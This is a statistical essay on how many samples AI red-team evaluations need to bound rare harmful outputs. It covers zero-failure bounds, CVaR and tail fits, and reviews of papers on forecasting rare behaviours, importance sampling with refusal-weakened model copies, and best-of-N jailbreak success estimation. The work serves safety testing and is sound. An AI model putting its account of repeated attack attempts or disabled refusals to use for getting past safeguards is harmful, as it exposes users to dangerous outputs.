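Suppose a fraction $p$ of responses exceed a severity threshold that the evaluator fixed before the run. All $n$ independent responses then stay below it with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$, the evaluator wants this probability to be no larger than $\varphi$, the tolerated chance of a false all-clear. Taking logarithms of $(1-p)^n \le \varphi$ and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

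$$n \ge \frac{\ln \varphi}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a 1% rate and $\varphi = 0.05$, this is 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, so the run needs 299 clean responses. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the run needs roughly $3/p$. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean responses, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes 29,956.

The formula counts exceedances and ignores their size, so heavy tails do not affect it. However, a rule that allows no exceedances often fails good models. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has only a 74% chance of producing 299 clean responses and passing. Allowing one or two exceedances requires a longer run but makes such a model more likely to pass.

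| Exceedances allowed | Responses needed to rule out 1% | Chance that a model with a 0.1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The evaluator has to choose the row before the run, because extending a failed run gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 responses that all score below the threshold, while estimating that rate to within 20% of its value takes about 9,500 by the margin-of-error formula. If a judge misses half of the responses that exceed the threshold, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and ruling it out takes 598 such responses instead of 299.

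### What a clean run proves

A model with a 1% failure rate produces 299 clean responses in a row about 5% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% rate does so about 22% of the time. The run is therefore only about 4.5 times as likely under the lower rate, and it should shift an evaluator's odds toward that rate by the same factor.

Bandana Kaur develops this idea in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur compares an elevated rate $p$ with an acceptable rate $p/2$ and asks how many clean responses it takes to shift the odds towards the acceptable rate by a chosen factor $F$:

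$$n \ge \frac{\ln F}{\ln\left(\dfrac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)}.$$

| Standard | 1% rate | 0.1% rate | 0.01% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| False all-clear below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Doubling the odds takes fewer responses than the usual 5% standard, and the stricter factors take more. Kaur sets $F$ by multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay needs a factor of 100.

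Kaur finds that at $n = 520$, the size of the AdvBench collection of harmful prompts, a run with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure when the elevated rate is 1%. Both results favour the acceptable rate, because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 attempts. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a run with no failures favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.3, while a run with one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

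All of these counts assume independent trials, so the choice of unit matters. An expert who sends 100 probes, each adapted to the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial would start again with a different operator or random seed. Kaur shows that a few such campaigns can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if they succeed often against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones. With hypothetical success rates of 90% and 10%, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate.

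Published results can leave the unit unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four out of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal when the model answered each prompt five times. The interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers outside the company can't calculate the share of *responses* that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

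A clean run with repeated responses contains no variation from which to estimate the correlation within prompts, so the evaluator cannot calculate a design effect. The safe choice is to count prompts, not responses, when applying the formula. Even then, the result covers only prompts like those in the run. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries were ordinary traffic, however, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

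### A high quantile

An evaluator can fix a threshold and estimate how often scores exceed it, or fix a share, such as 1%, and estimate the threshold that this share of scores exceeds. The second estimate is a quantile, and the evaluator can compute a confidence interval for it from the ordered scores without any assumption about the shape of the tail.

Let $x_q$ be the true quantile at level $q$. Each score independently lies above $x_q$ with probability $1-q$, so the number of scores above it, $K$, follows a binomial distribution. The interval from the $b$-th highest score to the $a$-th highest contains $x_q$ whenever $K$ is at least $a$ and less than $b$, which has probability

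$$\Pr(a \le K \le b-1).$$

With 1,000 responses and $q = 0.99$, $K$ has a mean of 10 and lies between 4 and 16 with probability 96.4%. The interval therefore runs from the 17th-highest score to the 4th-highest. On the example score, where the true 99th percentile is 2.32, the interval would typically run from about 1.5 to 4.1.

The highest of $n$ scores exceeds $x_q$ with probability $1-q^n$. Requiring this to be 95% gives the zero-failure formula again, so the highest of 299 scores is a valid 95% upper limit for the 99th percentile. This limit is often well above the true percentile. For the example score it would typically be about 5.4, more than twice the true value. With fewer than 299 responses, even the highest score is not a valid upper limit, and getting one requires a known maximum or an assumption about the tail.

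For planning, the standard error of an estimated quantile in a large run is

$$\frac{1}{f(x_q)}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},$$

where $f(x_q)$ is the density of the scores at the quantile. Scores that are thinly spread around the quantile make it hard to locate. If the excesses above it follow an exponential distribution with scale $\sigma$, the density there is $(1-q)/\sigma$ and the standard error becomes $\sigma\sqrt{q/((1-q)n)}$. Estimating the 95th percentile to within $0.1\sigma$ then takes about 7,300 responses.

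A quantile doesn't depend on how large the scores beyond it are. If the worst 0.5% of responses became ten times as harmful, the 99th percentile would stay the same. A low quantile can also be useless when most harm scores are zero, as with the example score, whose 90th percentile is zero.

### Averaging the worst scores

CVaR does respond to the size of the worst scores. At level $q$ it is

$$C_q = x_q + \frac{E[(X-x_q)^+]}{1-q},$$

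where $(X-x_q)^+$ is the amount by which a score exceeds the quantile, or zero if it doesn't. The usual estimate is the average of the highest $(1-q)n$ scores. In large runs its variance is the variance of $(X-x_q)^+$ divided by $(1-q)^2 n$, which works out as

$$\frac{v + q\,(C_q - x_q)^2}{(1-q)\,n},$$

with $v$ the variance of the scores above the quantile. The first term is the noise in averaging the $(1-q)n$ tail scores. The second arises because the run also has to estimate where the tail begins.

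For an exponential tail with scale $\sigma$, $v = \sigma^2$ and $C_q - x_q = \sigma$, so the variance is $\sigma^2(1+q)/((1-q)n)$. At $q = 0.95$ this equals $39\sigma^2/n$. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to a tenth of the tail's scale gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 39}{0.1^2} \approx 15{,}000.$$

About 750 of those responses would lie in the tail. Estimating the mean to the same margin would take 385 responses if the score followed the same exponential distribution over its whole range.

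| Level | Quantile to within 0.1σ | CVaR to within 0.1σ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,500 | 7,300 |
| 95% | 7,300 | 15,000 |
| 99% | 38,000 | 76,400 |
| 99.9% | 383,800 | 767,900 |

A heavier tail raises $v$. If the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution with tail shape $\xi$, their mean is $\sigma/(1-\xi)$ and their variance is $\sigma^2/((1-\xi)^2(1-2\xi))$. Putting these into the formula gives the sample sizes needed to estimate the 95% CVaR, again to within $0.1\sigma$.

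| Tail shape ξ | Samples |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 7,950 |
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 0.25 | 40,300 |
| 0.4 | 127,000 |
| 0.45 | 278,000 |
| 0.5 or more | no finite answer |

The factor $1-2\xi$ reaches zero at $\xi = 1/2$, where the squared excesses stop having a finite average. When $1/2 \le \xi < 1$, the estimated CVaR still approaches the true value as the sample grows, but a single new response can shift it a long way and no margin-of-error formula applies.

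On the example score, the worst 5% of responses are exactly the non-zero ones, so the 95% CVaR is the mean divided by 0.05 and needs about as many samples as the mean does. Estimating the 99% CVaR with a relative margin of 20% takes about 7,200 responses, and the 99.9% CVaR takes about 33,000. These sample sizes make the interval narrow enough, but not necessarily trustworthy. The excess $(X-x_q)^+$ at the 99% level has a skewness of about 43, so by Cochran's rule the normal interval needs about 46,000 responses to be trustworthy.

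The estimate also tends to be too low. It is approximately the smallest value of $c + \overline{(X-c)^+}/(1-q)$ over all cut-offs $c$, where the bar denotes the run's average. Taking the smallest of many noisy values tends to pick one that came out low by chance. The bias is small when the tail contains hundreds of scores, but with 100 responses, the estimated 99% CVaR is just the highest score in the run.

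Alternatively, the evaluator can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses, which gives CVaR estimates at levels beyond the data. This replaces the noise in the highest scores with uncertainty about $\xi$. With 50 excesses and a true $\xi$ of 0.3, the 95% interval for $\xi$ runs from about −0.06 to 0.66. The average excess is $0.94\sigma$ at the lower end and $2.9\sigma$ at the upper end, so the final interval will be too narrow unless it includes the uncertainty about $\xi$.

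### Ranking models by their worst responses

The best-known earlier application to language models is *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* by Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), who compared models using stochastic dominance, a concept from finance. For a score where higher is better, one model dominates another in the second-order sense if the average score over its worst fraction p of responses is at least as high for every p. They tested for such differences with a central limit theorem and bootstrap estimates of the variance, and applied the tests to toxic output and drift from instructions.

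Ranking models by dominance is demanding but useful, since a model cannot win by being slightly better on average if its worst responses are much worse. It also needs the sample sizes above, because the most extreme fractions have the fewest scores. The central limit theorem for a tail average requires a finite variance, which damage in dollars may not have. Dominance can also leave two models unranked, when one is better on the worst 1% of responses and the other on the worst 10%.

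In Zhou's study of tail shape, five of the six pairs of models differed too much in mean or CVaR to count as matched. An evaluator ranking models will therefore probably learn more from tail averages, which can differ visibly, than from tail shapes. Much of the recent work on rare harms instead tries to estimate very small probabilities with far fewer samples than the formulas above require.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

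In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a large deployment. They reason that even if a prompt produces no harmful response in one attempt, it still has some probability of producing one. They call this the elicitation probability, which is continuous, unlike the outcome of a single attempt.

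The method transforms each prompt's elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and assumes that $\psi$ has an exponential tail, so the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given $\psi$ falls linearly with $\psi$. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. Under this fit, $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts typically has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third each time. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is then about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%.

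To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous substances. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

- About 72% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. When the test had 900 requests and the deployment 90,000, the figure was 86%.
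- The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal distribution to all the probabilities. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off.
- The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler method. For safety, this is the better direction in which to be biased.

The specific answer was a stand-in for harm in general, because a model can word the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete responses to each request and checked them for a key term. The forecasts remained accurate, but this method needs much more sampling, since testing 1,000 requests takes at least 100,000 responses.

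The forecast depends on ten data points and on the assumption that deployment requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers who adapt to the model would violate that assumption. The largest deployment with a known answer had only a few hundred thousand requests, so forecasts for billions of requests are untested.

### Sampling from a riskier copy

Importance sampling speeds up the measurement of one prompt's failure rate. The evaluator draws responses from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful ones far more often, then corrects for the alteration. Each response $x$ receives a weight,

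$$w(x) = \frac{\Pr(x \text{ from the original model})}{\Pr(x \text{ from the copy})},$$

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful responses divided by the total number of responses. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average for any copy that can produce everything the original can.

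Angell, Singhal and colleagues built such copies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by changing the model's internal activations. They mixed some of the original model back in to keep the response weights from getting too large, and chose the strength of the change automatically. They compared 1,000 weighted responses with 10,000 ordinary ones for each of 313 harmful requests, on five small models. The method gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and measured rates around one in 10,000 with 500 responses. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

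Ordinary sampling showed why such measurements are needed. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable words, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless-looking rewordings of a request also changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one wording is little help in predicting the rate for another.

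Some of the estimates have no independent check. Angell and colleagues report one rate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, but their comparison runs could not detect rates much below one in 10,000, and their accuracy comparison leaves out requests with no failures in the comparison run. Their test on unseen requests was also easy. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both parts.

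Importance sampling has a weakness similar to that of pilots. If the original model has a way of causing harm that the copy almost never uses, the rare response that shows it will have an enormous importance weight. Most runs will miss that response and produce a failure rate that is too low, with a narrow interval. The method also requires the model's weights, or at least the probability that each model assigns to every word, which outside evaluators often cannot obtain.

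Pernice and Aranguri avoid the weights by measuring a series of models between the original and a copy whose refusals have been disabled. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line from the copy to the original, so an evaluator can measure the rate where it is high and extend the line. On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to separate prompts that fail at least once in 100,000 attempts from prompts that never do. That reduction applies to sorting prompts into the two groups and is weaker evidence of how accurate each estimated rate is. The straight-line pattern was observed on one small model and has no theory behind it.

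### Many attempts at the same request

Attackers can retry, so an evaluator may want the share of harmful requests for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict this share for large $N$ from a small number of attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has its own success rate per attempt and that these rates follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of requests that survive all $N$ attempts then shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. If $A_n$ is the share of requests that succeeded within $n$ attempts, the prediction is

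$$A_N \approx 1 - (1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.4. The prediction for 1,000 attempts is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 84%. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have success rates close to zero, so additional attempts help slowly. (One passage in the paper states the reverse, but its formulas agree with this reading.)

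Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three ways of generating attempts, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The errors in the paper's main results average 1.66 percentage points across the 12 combinations, though its introduction gives 1.25. Plugging each request's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^N$ was off by 12.04 points, because this treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

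SABER used a tenth as many attempts in this test, 15,900 instead of 159,000. Extrapolating from 100 attempts to a million would be much riskier than extrapolating to 1,000, because the fit depends on how many requests have success rates near zero, and 100 attempts provide little information about that. The average error was 1.7 points with 159 requests, but the error reached 6.05 points for one combination. Using 80 requests raised the average error only to 2.1 points, and using 40 raised it to 2.9. The fitted parameters describe the chosen set of requests, so a different set needs a new fit.

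### What a severity score would need

The methods of Jones et al., Angell et al., Feng et al., and Pernice, Aranguri et al. all treat harm as pass or fail, even when the judge produces a graded score, as in Angell et al. They differ in how easily they extend to a continuous score.

Importance sampling extends most directly to severity scores. Replacing the harmful-or-not label with the severity score $s(x)$ gives an unbiased estimate of the mean severity, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(x_i)\,s(x_i)$. The evaluator can also sort the responses by severity, add up their weights from the top until they reach 1% of the number of responses, and take the weighted average of those scores as the 99% CVaR. However, the copy has to produce responses across the whole range of severity, because a copy tuned to produce one kind of clear failure may miss both the moderate harms, which matter for the mean, and the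 most extreme ones.

The extrapolation methods would need a separate fit at each severity threshold. The fits would have to be consistent, since the estimated chance of exceeding a score of 10 must not be larger than the chance of exceeding 5. The fits at the higher thresholds would be the least reliable because few responses score that high, and CVaR depends most on those fits.

The method of Liu and colleagues already starts from a continuous score. It generates many responses in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end badly. It continues several copies of those that seem likely to end badly and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Every word still comes from the original model, so the final weighted responses give an unbiased estimate of the chance that a score exceeds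 any given threshold. The mean of a non-negative score is the integral of that chance over all thresholds above zero, so the same responses also estimate the mean severity.

Liu and colleagues tested whether responses collected for one threshold can be reused at another, using a small story-writing model with a toxicity classifier as the scorer. They set up each method for a threshold of 5 and then reused the responses for a threshold of 3. Their method that uses the model's internal state gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value. Angell's method and one other, which both sample from a distribution built for the original threshold, gave estimates about 60% too low. The reference run contained about 300 responses above the lower threshold, so it was fairly precise, and the result is good evidence that responses collected for one threshold can give misleading estimates at another.

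Their results for rarer events are less reliable. On another prompt, the reference probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ was based on about 13 responses out of roughly a million, so its relative standard error is about 28%. That is too imprecise to make differences of a few percentage points between methods meaningful. Estimates from individual runs of the best version also varied by more than the probability itself, and its gain over ordinary sampling was only about a factor of two.

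Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated the complete distribution of a continuous score, reading difficulty, which should be low for a model trained on children's stories. Their sampler repeatedly cuts a response at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours extreme scores. They ran it with different strengths of this preference and corrected for each to reconstruct the distribution that ordinary sampling would give. According to the conference's lay summary of the paper, 8 million generations were enough to study responses that should occur once in a hundred trillion.

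No ordinary run could confirm a probability that small, so Dorman and colleagues compared the results from half of their sampling steps with those from all of them. In parts of the tail the estimates changed by nearly 100%, so the researchers consider those values correct only to within an order of magnitude. Many of the hardest-to-read responses were a single syllable repeated dozens of times. A harm classifier could also give its highest scores to nonsense.

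A score that is zero for most responses also can't guide such a sampler, because a harmless response and a nearly harmful one get the same score. Dorman and colleagues recommend steering with a second score that varies smoothly and correlates with the score of interest, such as a reward model's output. The example score is zero for 95% of responses, so an evaluator would have to find and test a second score before the method could save any samples.
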